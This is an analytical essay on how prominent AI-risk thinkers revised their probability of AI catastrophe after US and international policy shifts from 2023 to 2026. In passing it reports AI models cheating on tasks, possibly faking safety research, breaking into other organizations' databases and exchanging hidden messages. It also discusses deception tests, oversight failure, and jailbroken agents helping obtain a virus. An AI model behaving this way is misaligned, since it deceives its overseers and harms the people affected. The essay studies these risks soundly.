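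He first showed that people had made this assumption. In a 2022 story, Marius Hobbhahn imagined someone using AI to make a virus that kills about 1,000 people, and a public that forgets such incidents as quickly as it forgets an oil spill. Yudkowsky had argued in 2017 that there would be no "fire alarm" for advanced AI, meaning no event after which everybody would know it was time to act. In a 2011 debate, Yudkowsky had pictured a small team building the decisive system in a basement, which would leave governments nothing to react to beforehand.

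Stefan Schubert, a critic of this way of thinking, had already answered Hobbhahn. He argued that an oil spill is a familiar kind of accident, so it doesn't make people expect a wave of worse ones. A lethal accident with a new, poorly understood technology that gets more powerful every year would, he thought, frighten them much more. Schubert had written about the general error as early as 2016, calling it "sleepwalk bias".

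Barnett thought the events of 2023 had proved Schubert right. He cited Biden's order, the summit, the extinction statement and a congressional hearing on AI risk, all of which happened while AI was still fairly harmless and had tiny economic effects. He therefore expected regulation to become stricter and broader as AI grew more powerful. He reasoned that people think ahead, often listen to experts, and naturally care about not being killed by AI. He also expected AI to improve visibly over several years, which would give governments time to study failures before they became fatal.

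He gave a 60 to 90 percent chance that before 2035 the United States would adopt rules with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models, for example by testing a model in a simulation or having a separate "lie detector" model assess its answers. On the condition that AI transformed the world before 2035, his range was 75 to 94 percent. By December 2026, with eight years left in the forecast period, the United States had gone no further than the voluntary Accord.

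Barnett gave no p(doom) in the post, so it doesn't document a revision. He made a claim about how q would change over time, and he said in the discussion that he didn't consider the policies of 2023 sufficient. If he was right, a forecaster who had assumed that humanity would be inattentive should have made one large revision in 2023 and then only small ones as the expected laws passed. Barnett himself had little reason to revise, since by his own account he had been predicting broad regulation for over a year.

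He also did not think that more regulation would necessarily be good. He worried more about hasty rules than about a lack of rules, and gave the example of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which Congress passed in 1998 to stop copyright violations. The law made it a crime to bypass digital locks, even for people who infringed no copyright, and some critics think this discouraged research on cryptography.

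### Attention and effective policy

The replies were largely about what the 2023 response was evidence of. Harrison Durland, who commented on Barnett's post, wanted case studies or base rates for the inference from political talk to real action. He still feared that governments would delay action, water it down or divert it to lesser risks, and then move on to the next crisis. But he agreed that the preceding weeks should have changed the minds of people who thought governments would do nothing useful. This concession seems about right, because the events were strong evidence that governments would not ignore the problem but only weak evidence that they would succeed in dealing with it.

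Another reader made the same distinction when discussing tests for deception. Governments had been more "directionally right" than this reader expected, which justified some revision, but whether they would get the details right was a separate question. A good law would have to specify which kind of deception it targeted, and researchers didn't yet have tools that could detect the most dangerous kinds. A third reader complained that the Bletchley Declaration was very vague and barely mentioned the control of AI.

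Sammy Martin was more optimistic. A few days after the summit, Martin pointed out that the new British institute planned to develop tests for behavior that might lead to a loss of control, including deceiving human operators. Barnett had considered that society might fail to deal with deception either because it didn't worry or because superficial tests quickly reassured it. Martin considered the first possibility "empirically falsified" and the second close to it. The claim about the second is too strong, because a plan to write a test doesn't show whether the test will be any good or what officials will do about a model that fails it.

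Some people thought even competent regulation would be far from enough. Greg Colbourn, who regards doom as the default outcome of advanced AI, was worried that the summit had not considered a moratorium. In his view, governments were accepting a risk of catastrophe at least 1,000 times higher than they would accept from nuclear power. Another reader found the year's moves slightly encouraging because they made an eventual halt to AI development a bit more likely. But this reader wrote that "little short of a Stop" would much reduce their alarm while scientists understood AI systems so poorly.

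That reader also guessed that the argument about governments was mostly an argument about alignment, and I think most of the thread supports that guess.

Which policies count as effective depends on how hard alignment is. If it is fairly easy, ordinary testing rules are enough, and these became more likely in 2023. If it is extremely hard, only a long halt is enough, and nobody at Bletchley proposed one. Two people could therefore agree on everything that governments had done and would do, but disagree about whether q had changed. Barnett acknowledged that alignment might be too hard for any normal amount of regulation, but saw no strong evidence for this.

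Readers also argued about whether the response would have happened by itself. Ulrik Horn suggested that it might be partly due to years of funding and work by effective altruists, in which case it could fade if the money or the talent went elsewhere. Another reader pointed to China, where arguments about extinction had less influence. China had regulated recommendation algorithms and deepfakes in 2022, and in 2023 it required developers of generative AI to try to provoke bad outputs from their models. Governments evidently regulate AI without prompting from people who fear extinction. But the same reader thought those people had influenced key provisions of Biden's order, and provisions of that sort matter most for p(doom).

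One skeptical reader, who distinguished attention from effective policy, gave a roughly 40 percent chance that by late 2025, respected AI safety people from different camps would clearly describe Biden's order as largely unhelpful or disappointing, for example because it had served as cover for speeding AI up. The order did not last long enough to test this prediction fairly.

### Whether pessimists should have revised further

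Martin had argued since 2020 that people underrate how strongly societies respond to crises. Pessimists who found it obvious in 2021 that AI would transform the world within a couple of decades saw governments do nothing, and probably concluded that governments were incapable of dealing with it. Martin thought the pessimists were mistaken because officials hadn't yet understood how much AI would change the world, and would act once they did, though not necessarily well.

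Martin placed the events of 2023 at about the 60th percentile of their own expectations for AI governance, and at the 98th percentile of some other people's. A 60th-percentile outcome is only slightly better than expected, so it gives little reason to revise an estimate. People for whom it was a 98th-percentile outcome either saw unusually good luck or had a poor model of governments, and the second explanation is usually more likely.

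In a separate exchange, one commenter argued that "doomers" had been far too pessimistic about governance before ChatGPT and weren't learning enough from it. The commenter thought they should conclude that they had relied too heavily on their own models of the world, expected AI to take off too fast, or had too high a p(doom). On this reasoning, q should rise, and r0 should also fall, because a picture of the world that was wrong about governments may also be wrong about the danger.

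The respondent admitted having been generally pessimistic about policy from about 2018 to 2021. They conceded that, contrary to an older post, some developments had alarmed a good number of people and changed the situation, and they concluded that they should trust Yudkowsky's rhetoric less where no clearly stated model supported it. On the main charge, however, they replied that the right level of pessimism "remains to be seen". It still seemed quite likely to them that within a handful of years governments would do things that were catastrophically counterproductive, not merely useless.

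Both sides of the exchange have a point. The pessimists had predicted that governments wouldn't pay attention and that they wouldn't help, and by the end of 2023 only the first prediction had failed. Someone who gets one of two related predictions badly wrong should trust the other less, and how much less depends on whether both came from the same mistake. Pessimists who had thought politicians incapable of noticing anything should therefore have revised a lot, and much more than those who had thought them incapable of understanding a technical problem. Neither side gave a numerical estimate before or after the government response.

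### Estimates that stayed put or remain unclear

The philosopher Toby Ord welcomed the government response but didn't change his estimate. In *The Precipice* (2020), he had put the risk of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at 1 in 10 over the next hundred years. In a talk in early 2024, he described an "amazing shift" in opinion within 16 months, starting with the US export controls on advanced chips in October 2022 and ending with Biden's order, the declaration that 28 countries and the EU signed at Bletchley, and the new institutes.

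Ord counted better governance as good news, but he thought the race among the world's largest companies would push AI labs into riskier releases and hinder helpful regulation. He saw both benefits and drawbacks in the shift from game-playing agents to language models. Language models were trained on a vast amount of text about human values and aren't agents by nature, but training them takes so much computing power that once cautious labs had come to depend on corporate partners. His overall verdict on AI risk was "mixed", with no clear direction.

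Ord also explained that he offered no new figures because he had usually rounded the old ones to the nearest factor of ten, and none of the risks had moved that far. On that scale, anything from about 3 to 32 percent rounds to 1 in 10, so a fall like the forum commenter's five points would not show. Ord's unchanged figure is therefore evidence against the 2023 response having had a huge effect on his thinking, but not against a modest one.

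In the same talk, he discussed climate change and distinguished actions that had lowered the risk from discoveries that it had been lower all along. Other people's revisions tend to blur this distinction, which also applies to government responses to AI. A testing institute might make the world safer, or its creation might show that governments had always been more willing to act than a forecaster had assumed. The commenter who cited governments' unexpected seriousness was mostly reporting a discovery about their willingness to act, which can still hold after any particular order is repealed.

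In a May 2023 essay, Joe Carlsmith noted that the world had been more sympathetic to concerns about AI than some pessimists expected, which made them more optimistic, "however marginally". He himself had become more worried at a gut level in those months, because the danger had begun to feel concrete.

More than a week after the autumn's announcements, a user looked at four questions on AI risk on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, and saw no significant fall. If anything, the estimated risk seemed to have gone up. This is weak evidence, because the user had only glanced at the ends of the graphs. Another person suggested that the forecasters might be slow to react, that they might have already accounted for a government response, or that more pessimistic people might have joined in the meantime. The first user concluded that their own enthusiasm had followed the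 amount of media coverage more closely than any real change in the risk.

It is harder to tell whether Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread the idea of AI catastrophe, revised his estimate. One reader inferred that it had fallen, since Bostrom had welcomed the greater attention to risk and now worried that humanity might overshoot and never build advanced AI. Another reader, paraphrasing an interview that Bostrom gave to the broadcaster Liv Boeree, replied that his estimate had risen, at least when he included dangers beyond AI. Both could be right, because his estimate of the risk from AI could have fallen while his estimate of the total risk rose. As for his earlier views, one reader recalled that Bostrom had put the risk below 50 percent in a lecture on the book, and another thought he had believed in 2014 that it was below 20 percent. These figures are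 only upper bounds, and none of this evidence documents a revision.

Only two people in this group meet that standard. A forum commenter went from about 30 to about 25 percent, and Kokotajlo went from 85 to 70 percent. Of the two, only Kokotajlo is an established AI researcher, and he cited scientists, companies, public opinion and technical work, but no act of government. Therefore, only one documented revision was attributed mainly to the government response, and it was not made by an established researcher.

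## Personal estimates after the change in US policy of 2025

The US turn toward acceleration alarmed many people who worry about AI, but few of them published new estimates. It is hard to find an established researcher who published estimates from before and after the turn and gave a US government decision as the main reason for the change. Gary Marcus came closest, but he attributed the change in his estimate mostly to Elon Musk.

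### Alarm after the Paris summit

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, had one of the strongest reactions. He had thought little of the text of the Bletchley Declaration but hoped that the further summits promised with it would build on it. He gave up that hope after the Paris summit of February 2025, where Vice President Vance spoke. Mowshowitz wrote that the situation was "even worse than we thought" and accused the Trump administration of making humanity's annihilation more likely.

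He inferred that the chance to pass federal rules before a crisis might already be gone. If the government acted later, it would probably be reacting to a disaster, with poor information, too little expertise and no international cooperation to build on. In terms of the formula for p(doom), he had lowered q, the chance of effective policy, and he expected late policy to remove less of the danger. But he told readers not to despair, since more capable AI would force people to face the problem and the politics could change quickly. He wrote in one heading that the odds were against us, but he gave no percentage.

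His published figure was 60 percent at one time and 70 percent in September 2025. Losing all hope of effective policy could explain the whole rise if he had previously given such policy at least a one in seven chance, which is a modest assumption. But his reason may well have been technical, since he gave the later figure on a podcast whose title mentions longer timelines and doom caused by reinforcement learning, a way of training models by rewarding success.

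Later that February, the administration seemed about to fire every probationary employee (anyone recently hired or promoted) at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which housed the US AI Safety Institute. Mowshowitz warned that this would gut the government's main source of AI expertise and its only way to test models on classified matters. Again, he was warning about what the government would be able to do, and he gave no estimate of survival. The institute survived, and by 2026 companies were agreeing to give it early access to their models. Anyone who had raised an estimate because of the threatened cuts should therefore have lowered it, at least in part.

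The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's closing statement, but this was not clearly a rejection of safety, because the statement avoided catastrophic risks. Some people who fear those risks were glad that the two governments had refused. Mowshowitz thought Britain was right not to sign. He complained that the US delegation had demanded the omissions and then still hadn't signed.

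Yoshua Bengio wrote after the Paris summit that world leaders needed to take the risks much more seriously and had missed an opportunity to do so there. His published estimate of 20 percent dates from July 2023. He based it partly on a 50 percent chance of human-level AI within a decade, and partly on a more than 50 percent chance that AI would be turned against humanity on a large scale, either by itself or by its users. Neither figure directly concerns regulation, though the second might rise if governments did less. Dario Amodei also called the summit a missed opportunity. His later estimate of 25 percent is the top of a 10 to 25 percent range also published under his name, so it doesn't show that he changed his mind because of the summit.

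### Marcus and the conduct of xAI

In May 2025 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticized the AI industry's claims, debated AI risk on Liron Shapira's podcast. Shapira described the question in *Gary Marcus vs. Liron Shapira* as whether p(doom) is about 50 percent or less than 1 percent. Two months later, in *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, Marcus put his estimate at "maybe 3%". He recalled that in May he had considered catastrophe likely but extinction "vanishingly unlikely", because humans are resourceful, genetically diverse and spread across the planet.

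Marcus changed his estimate mostly because of Musk and his company xAI. At the launch of the Grok 4 model on July 9, Musk had said that AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that if it wasn't, he would at least like to be alive to see it. Grok was producing praise of Hitler and sexually violent text, and xAI's explanation suggested to Marcus that the company was working by trial and error. It had apparently skipped or botched the tests that other companies run before a release. Musk also hoped to build tens of billions of robots. Marcus could imagine someone so powerful and careless accidentally releasing an AI that did enormous harm.

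US policy was a background condition in this argument. Marcus wrote that the risk was real "especially in the current anti-regulatory regime" and complained that there was almost no regulation of AI. But Trump had revoked Biden's order in January and Vance had spoken in February, months before Marcus called extinction vanishingly unlikely, so those events can't explain a change that took place between May and July. They may have increased the effect of the xAI news on his estimate. In the earlier worked example, raising r0 (the risk without effective policy) by ten points adds 5.6 points to the estimate when the chance of effective policy is 30 percent and 7.2 points when it is 10 percent.

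While Marcus was drafting his post, the Washington Post reported that the Defense Department had begun using Grok. He treated this as one more example of people using unreliable AI where mistakes are dangerous. He also took some comfort from Musk's fading political influence. Company conduct therefore explains most of the revision. Marcus's revised estimate was still lower than those of most people in the industry.

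### Hendrycks, Tegmark and Kokotajlo

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, raised his estimate from about 20 percent to more than 80 percent in two years. He gave the higher figure in 2023, so the reversal of 2025 did not cause it. If anything, the figure also counts against the first half of the usual account, since governments were supposedly reassuring people that year. In an interview for TIME's *Dan Hendrycks*, after he had joined xAI, he called competitive pressures "the largest risk factor". This suggests that racing between companies led him to raise his estimate, although it hardly accounts for 60 points by itself. He hoped that governments or international institutions would relieve the pressure, so his estimate could in principle fall if they did.

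Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, published an estimate of more than 90 percent on April 30, 2025. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) attributes the figure to a calculation he had carried out, although the date would fit a reaction to Paris. The estimate is conditional on someone building a highly advanced AI.

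*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), a paper Tegmark co-wrote, deals with the probability that oversight fails when weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. Each time people rely on such oversight, the chance of keeping control shrinks, and the paper suggests that wise policy could make these occasions rarer. If each occasion has a 10 percent chance of failure, the chance of still being in control is about 59 percent after five occasions and about 35 percent after ten (0.9 to the power 10). At Tegmark's own estimate of 90 percent, a single occasion leaves a 10 percent chance of keeping control, so policy would help mainly by preventing or postponing the first one.

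In 2023, Daniel Kokotajlo put the probability of AI catastrophe at 70 percent. About 20 of the remaining 30 points rested on hope for an agreement to hold off dangerous AI. In April 2025, after Trump's return and the Paris summit, his estimate was 70 to 80 percent. If his other hopes were unchanged, his hope for an agreement had fallen by at most about half under the new administration, and perhaps not at all.

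Other people expressed alarm but had no earlier estimate on record for comparison. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, said in Merion West's interview *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* that the end of humanity was more likely than not "on the current trajectory". This wording allows that governments could change the trajectory, but it doesn't show that a government had raised his estimate. In *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, worried about the technology itself. He argued that if companies can't prove fairly weak systems safe, they can't expect far more powerful ones to be safe.

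At least one estimate fell in the same period. In *My AI Vibes are Shifting*, a forum post from September 2025, the writer went from perhaps 5 percent to about 1 percent, but warned that these were "vibes" and that the post had taken about half an hour. The writer considered geopolitics, granting in a footnote that China doesn't seem to want a race, but counted this as making things less bad than they could have been, since the West would have developed AI anyway. Such an informal estimate is weak evidence, but no weaker than many of the high estimates.

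### The interviews of December 2025

In December 2025, MIT Technology Review published interviews with prominent people in AI safety about whether the setbacks of the preceding months had changed their views. According to Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, the interviewer's own account, 20 people who study or advocate AI safety and governance remained committed to their cause. Most of them thought dangerous AI was slightly further off than they had thought a year earlier. The researcher Jeffrey Ladish said, "Thank God we have more time."

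Kokotajlo made the clearest complaint about politics, saying that AI policy "seems to be getting worse" and calling public statements by two White House advisers "deranged and/or dishonest". Geoffrey Hinton, asked about the last few years, described a change for the better, saying that people who are hard to dismiss, such as the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, were now calling the technology dangerous. He also said that China's leaders understood the danger much better because many of them are engineers.

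Russell and Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, remained concerned for reasons that did not depend on US policy. Russell said that the case for concern "isn't about imminence", and Toner said that the work would be urgent even if human-level AI took 30 years. Neither gave a new probability of catastrophe in these remarks.

The lack of new estimates makes sense if the technical and political news roughly cancelled out. Suppose A (the chance of dangerous AI) falls from 0.8 to 0.7 because progress looks slower, and q falls from 0.3 to 0.1 because of US policy. The estimate then rises only from 24.8 to 25.9 percent, so a forecaster could be furious about the policy and still give almost the same number.

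The two kinds of news were also connected. After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in August, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, the White House advisers whom Kokotajlo criticized, said that events had proved the warnings wrong. Many interviewees worried that Washington was overreacting to short-term failures and might undo some real progress. The EU was putting its AI Act into effect, California had passed SB 53, the first major American AI safety bill, and some members of Congress had taken an interest in the risks. A forecaster who blamed "policy" for a higher estimate that winter might therefore have been reacting partly to how officials interpreted a weak product launch.

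### Whether the turn came as news

Few people revised their estimates in 2025, perhaps because they had already accounted for the repeal of Biden's order when Trump won the election. One reader of Mowshowitz's post on Paris similarly argued that it would be an overreaction to give up because politicians and chief executives were behaving as they usually do.

If that explanation is right, estimates should have risen in the weeks after the election. Three well-known people published high figures within a month of it. Andrew Critch, founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, gave 85 percent, the AI researcher Connor Leahy at least 90 percent, and Emad Mostaque, a co-founder of the AI company Stability AI, 50 percent. But one figure from each person isn't enough to show a rise, since all three may have held the same view in October.

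The explanation also fits the repeal better than the Paris summit. A forecaster could expect a new president to cancel his predecessor's order and still be surprised when the new administration's delegates pressed other governments to leave existential risk out of a joint statement. Mowshowitz evidently was surprised, because he wrote that he could no longer believe the summits might recover, as he had earlier tried to argue.

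It is also possible that the institutions of 2023 had never lowered the risk much. They were small and depended on companies' goodwill. People who hadn't lowered their estimates when governments created these institutions had no reduction to reverse when they were renamed. Toby Ord, for example, hadn't changed his estimate. The forum commenter whose estimate had fallen by five points would have had more reason to raise it again.

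Weak institutions could still have been a useful start. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an academic who studies AI risk, had written after the Bletchley summit that later summits should move toward binding commitments. For someone who had expected that to happen, the Paris summit removed the prospect of a treaty. That loss could raise their estimate of the probability of catastrophe by several percentage points, even if the 2023 declaration had barely lowered it.

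### After the partial turn of 2026

In February 2025 the forecaster Peter Wildeford pointed out that the political mood about AI had changed before and would change again. A reader of Mowshowitz's newsletter replied that they didn't expect another change for four years. Trump signed the order on voluntary model review 16 months later, which gave people who had stopped expecting the US government to act a good reason to raise q again. But Mowshowitz had predicted that any action would follow a scare and be badly thought out, and the improvised export controls of June 2026 fit that description well.

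*AI 2040: Plan A*, which Kokotajlo co-wrote, proposes delaying superintelligence. Soon after it was published, he changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan, according to Lawfare's *Latest in Podcasts and Multimedia*. His p(doom) need not have changed by the same amount.

Although the White House Accord of September 2026 had no legal force, Mowshowitz called it "nonzero Actual Progress". He laughed at Trump's claim that it was "morally binding", and he considered most of the promised controls so basic that no company could admit to lacking them. OpenAI already had a board committee of the kind the Accord requires, and he thought the committee had either been left out of the discussions over the Hugging Face breach or failed to act.

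Mowshowitz valued a sentence in the Accord in which the companies promise to meet regularly and set safety standards together. Competitors who do this normally risk a lawsuit for collusion. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had been planning a joint standards group, which Meta, xAI and Nvidia opposed, but all six signed the Accord. The government could still sue them in theory, but Mowshowitz thought it very unlikely to do so over meetings the companies had agreed to at the White House. He therefore considered the sentence close to an antitrust waiver.

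On this reading, the Accord raises q by making later cooperation easier, even if the audits achieve little. He admitted that the text contains nothing about slowing development, which would be the most valuable step for the companies to coordinate. He also feared that Congress would try again to block state AI laws before the new members took their seats, which would lower q. He didn't attach a probability to any of this.

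Marcus had already set a stricter standard in July 2025, when he wrote that voluntary agreements between companies were "not going to cut it" and called for liability, auditing, standards of malpractice and international treaties. The Accord provides for auditing but nobody can enforce it, so by that standard it should hardly lower his estimate. His disagreement with Mowshowitz is partly about timing. Forecasters have little reason to revise if they consider only whether the Accord makes this year's models safer, and somewhat more if they consider what it makes possible later.

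Estimates published around the time of the Accord can't show whether it reassured anyone. Geoffrey Irving's estimate of 50 percent, from mid-October, is conditional. Later that month Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, gave 5 to 50 percent, a range wide enough to hide almost any effect of policy. In September, the developer known as 15 had put the chance of extinction by 2100 below 1 percent, on the grounds that humanity will always find ways to intervene. The developer was already assuming a long series of successful responses, so one more should make little difference to the estimate.

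Technical news also gave reasons to revise estimates in the other direction. When Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent spread online that September, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) identified the past year's leaps in AI's autonomy, hacking ability and capacity to speed up AI research as the change underlying such figures. Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, also made a conditional statement without a number, writing that he expected humanity to lose control permanently if it built superintelligence without more robust alignment.

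By Thanksgiving Mowshowitz sounded more cheerful than he had after Paris. He gave thanks "that we are not dead yet, nor do we yet seem doomed", and for the growing number of people working to prevent a catastrophe. In the same newsletter he reported many new mathematical proofs by AI and joked that timelines had never been shorter. Better politics would lower his estimate and faster AI would raise it, but he didn't say which had mattered more.

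He was writing three weeks after Democrats won both houses of Congress. It is unclear whether that result changed anyone's estimate, and how much it should change one depends on the forecast's deadline. Trump has promised vetoes, and overriding one takes a two-thirds vote in each house. If every member votes, Democrats would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. Someone who expects dangerous AI before Trump's term ends in January 2029 should therefore raise q only a little, and even less if they had already expected the president's party to lose seats in a midterm.

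## Revisions explained by technical progress, incidents or a new method

Few people attributed a revised probability of AI catastrophe to the US political shift of 2025. Several became either more or less worried about AI in 2025 and 2026 but gave other reasons, and most of them cited what AI systems had begun to do. The person who published the most detailed calculation had mainly changed how he combined his own opinion with other people's.

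### Noah Smith and the obedient agent

Noah Smith, an economist and blogger, made one of the largest revisions. Smith (2025) wrote in December, in *My thoughts on AI safety*, that the consequences of inventing a godlike AI seemed at first "utterly unknowable". On Liron Shapira's podcast that month, he put the risk of human extinction at 0.1 percent. He returned in March 2026 for the episode *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!* and put the risk of extinction or the collapse of civilization at about 10 percent.

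The tenfold rise in the title compares Smith's 10 percent with the 1 percent he thinks he might have said earlier about collapse. The rise would be a hundredfold from his 0.1 percent, but that figure covered only extinction, while the 10 percent includes disasters with survivors. Smith wouldn't guess how likely the survivors are to rebuild, so a collapse may not be permanent.

Smith still thinks a superintelligent machine with its own goals would have little reason to kill people, but he changed his mind about AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. He had expected that as AI grew more powerful, it would start to refuse orders or misbehave, which would warn people. Coding agents convinced him that a system can become very capable and work unsupervised for a long time while staying obedient. He calls such a system a genie, a stage between the chatbot and the god, and considers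 it the most dangerous of the three because it will carry out a murderer's wishes. His main fear is that an angry teenager could use jailbroken agents to obtain an engineered virus.

His essay *Updated thoughts on AI risk* gives much the same explanation, without a number. In 2023 he had argued that language models could only talk, so they could destroy humanity only by persuading people to do it or teaching them how. He now calls it "a big miss" that he overlooked computer code, which is also a language. He also considers a famine caused by AI-written farm software that stops working, but ranks it lower because a rival company's AI could probably repair the software. (He blames the gloom of another recent post partly on a bad mood, since his rabbit had been sick.)

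Smith's reason for raising his estimate is clear, but the exact figure of 10 percent deserves little weight because of how he arrived at it. He questioned several AI models, whose first answer was 1.5 percent, and by his own account "badgered" them up to 10. He also looked at a 2023 study in which the forecasts clustered around zero and 10 percent, and decided that people had better act as if the higher group was right. Carlsmith recommends that anyone who goes from 0.1 to 10 percent in a year should just say "oops", and Smith more or less admitted that his earlier estimate was wrong.

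Smith said his estimate of the probability of catastrophe falls when agents go off track. He argued that a disobedient agent is a less reliable weapon for a human killer, and compared it to Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who declined to treat a false alarm as an American nuclear attack. When an agent does harm on its own, companies and governments also learn of the danger while the damage is still small. Smith thinks governments rarely prevent a kind of disaster they have never seen. He said the United States began to watch fertilizer sales closely only after the Oklahoma City bombing.

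Governments therefore matter to Smith's estimate, but no recent government action explains his revision. In explaining it, he mentioned neither Trump's December order against state AI laws nor the February dispute with Anthropic. He complains in his essay that governments aren't taking engineered viruses nearly seriously enough, but he presents this as an ongoing weakness, as Gary Marcus did with the lack of regulation.

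### How a forum author got from 3 to 17 percent

In June 2025 an author on the Effective Altruism Forum estimated a 2.76 percent chance that AI would doom humanity by 2040. A year later he raised his estimate to 17.42 percent. In the later post he quoted his earlier estimate as 3.38 percent, and the two versions of that estimate differ only in the first stage of his calculation.

He started with eleven claims that Shapira had collected, such as "AGI isn't coming soon" and "AI won't try to conquer the universe". Someone who doesn't expect doom has to accept at least one of them. He gave each claim a probability and combined these into an inside view, meaning his own estimate before he allowed for anyone else's opinion. This was 30.63 percent in the version that led to 2.76 percent, and 37.5 percent in the version he quoted later.

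He then multiplied the inside view by three discount factors: 0.75 because earlier predictions of humanity's end had failed, 0.2 because superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) thought the risk was tiny, and 0.6 because AI developers and government officials didn't act as if the danger was serious. The product of these factors is 0.09, so, as one commenter pointed out, he could never have published more than 9 percent, whatever he thought of the eleven claims.

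In 2026 the author decided that this method was wrong. His inside view had risen to 42.22 percent. He dropped two of the discounts and replaced the one for superforecasters with a weighted average, giving 60 percent of the weight to their median of 0.88 percent and 40 percent to his own figure:

0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 42.22 = 17.42

Making the changes one at a time separates the effect of the evidence from that of the method.

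| Change | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Earlier estimate, as he later quoted it | 3.4% |
| New evidence raises the inside view from 37.5% to 42.22% | 3.8% |
| He drops the discount for failed predictions | 5.1% |
| He drops the discount for developers and officials | 8.4% |
| He averages his view with the superforecasters' | 17.4% |

In this order, the new evidence accounts for less than half a point of a 14-point rise. Its share depends somewhat on the order. If he had changed the method first, his old inside view would have given 15.5 percent, leaving 1.9 points for the evidence. Starting from the original 30.63 percent would leave 4.6 points. But the method explains most of the rise in every version, as he says himself.

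He admits that the 60 percent weight is largely arbitrary. If he had given the superforecasters 80 percent, his new estimate would have been 9.1 percent, so the choice of weight affects his estimate more than everything he learned about AI that year. The comparison is also weak because his earlier estimate ran to 2040, while the superforecasters' median covers the period to 2050 and concerns any AI event that kills at least a tenth of humanity.

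Governance affects his calculation partly through one of the eleven claims, "We have a safe AI development process", which he takes to mean that humans would notice a misaligned AI and stop it from taking over. He raised the probability of this claim from 20 to 30 percent because a series of alarming but limited incidents had made companies and officials pay attention. This change lowered his inside-view estimate of catastrophe, but the total still rose because he became surer that advanced AI was coming soon and less hopeful that intelligence brings moral goodness. Models had broken into other organizations' databases and exchanged hidden messages while admitting that such acts were wrong.

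The other place is the discount for developers and officials, whose silence the author took in 2025 as a sign that they saw no serious danger. A commenter who worked in government told him that he vastly overestimated what top officials know and should ignore this evidence entirely. A year later he agreed and called his old argument politically naive. He added that the silence was over anyway, because more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had called for government help in slowing frontier AI development and the Trump administration had restricted two Anthropic models.

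The new official attention made him think a disaster was easier to stop, but it also confirmed that he had been wrong to find the earlier silence reassuring. Dropping the discount for that silence raised his estimate more than the year's evidence did. He had mainly changed his mind about how much officials know, so it would be a mistake to count the revision as a reaction to the US turn toward acceleration.

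### Faster and slower progress

In 2025, Bryan Caplan, an economist who is skeptical of AI doom, said he considered doom more likely than he had decades earlier, but only because AI had advanced faster than he expected. He said his probability of AI "salvation" had risen by the same multiple, and that he still thought any particular extreme outcome unlikely.

In the formula for p(doom), Caplan raised only A, the chance that dangerous AI arrives. He gave no numbers, but suppose he had once put A at 0.2, with a 5 percent chance of disaster and a 10 percent chance of salvation if such AI arrived. His overall probabilities would have been 1 percent for disaster and 2 percent for salvation. Raising A to 0.6 would triple both, to 3 and 6 percent, without anything about governments having to change.

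Slower progress can lower the estimate. In *My AI Vibes are Shifting*, the writer whose estimate fell from about 5 to about 1 percent noted that forecasts for advanced AI seemed to be moving later, which would leave more time for regulation. The writer was also reassured that AI revenue was spread across many companies, because governments can control a crowded industry more easily than one dominant company.

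The post also gave political reasons for lowering the estimate. The public was coming to dislike AI, and opponents had blocked a proposed moratorium on AI regulation. The writer therefore found some reassurance in American politics in 2025, whereas the usual account is that politics raised estimates that year. One commenter couldn't see how the listed reasons added up to a fall from 5 to 1 percent, and the post doesn't explain it.

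### Scott Alexander's 20 percent

Scott Alexander, who writes the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, published *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* in March 2023. The post lists other people's estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe, from 2 percent for Scott Aaronson to more than 90 percent for Eliezer Yudkowsky. Alexander's own estimate at the time is usually given as about 33 percent. He gave 20 percent in *My AI Opinions* in June 2026.

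He doesn't describe this 13-point difference as a fall, though it looks like one. He says he was already at 20 percent before he thought a pause in AI development was realistic.

The 20 percent covers only the chance that the first AIs humans can no longer stop will want to eliminate the human population. If they don't, Alexander sees a 30 percent chance that humanity permanently loses much of its potential in some other way, for example under a regime with abhorrent values. Counting both outcomes gives 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 44 percent, which is higher than his 2023 estimate of 33 percent. Whether his estimate has risen or fallen since then depends on which outcomes the 2023 figure included.

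His stated reasons for 20 percent mostly concern alignment. He finds language models surprisingly friendly and thinks they understand human values well. He also hopes that AI systems as good as the best human researchers will help solve the problem before anyone builds a system that could take over. But he notes that models already cheat on their tasks and that a misaligned AI might fake its safety research. If companies did only what ordinary business incentives encourage, he would put the risk at 50 percent.

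A possible pause has much less influence on his published number. He gives a 40 percent chance that the United States and China will agree on a well-designed pause in time, and says this should lower his estimate from 20 percent to perhaps 12. He keeps it at 20 for several reasons. A pause is more likely in worlds where AI develops slowly and with plenty of warning, and those worlds are safer anyway. A pause would also mostly postpone the danger, and delay alone doesn't lower a p(doom) that has no deadline.

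Alexander thinks his real estimate is a few points above 20 percent without a pause and a few points below it when he accounts for the possibility of one. He rounds both to 20, partly because people mock a number like 18, and admits that he may be too attached to a figure that sounds neither too high nor too low. A reader who saw only the published number would conclude that the possibility of a pause had not changed his estimate, though it may have lowered it by several points.

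### Yoshua Bengio's new optimism

Yoshua Bengio's optimism rose "by a big margin" in the year to January 2026, while the United States turned toward accelerating AI development, according to *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* (Goldman, 2026). He credited technical research at LawZero, the nonprofit he launched in June 2025.

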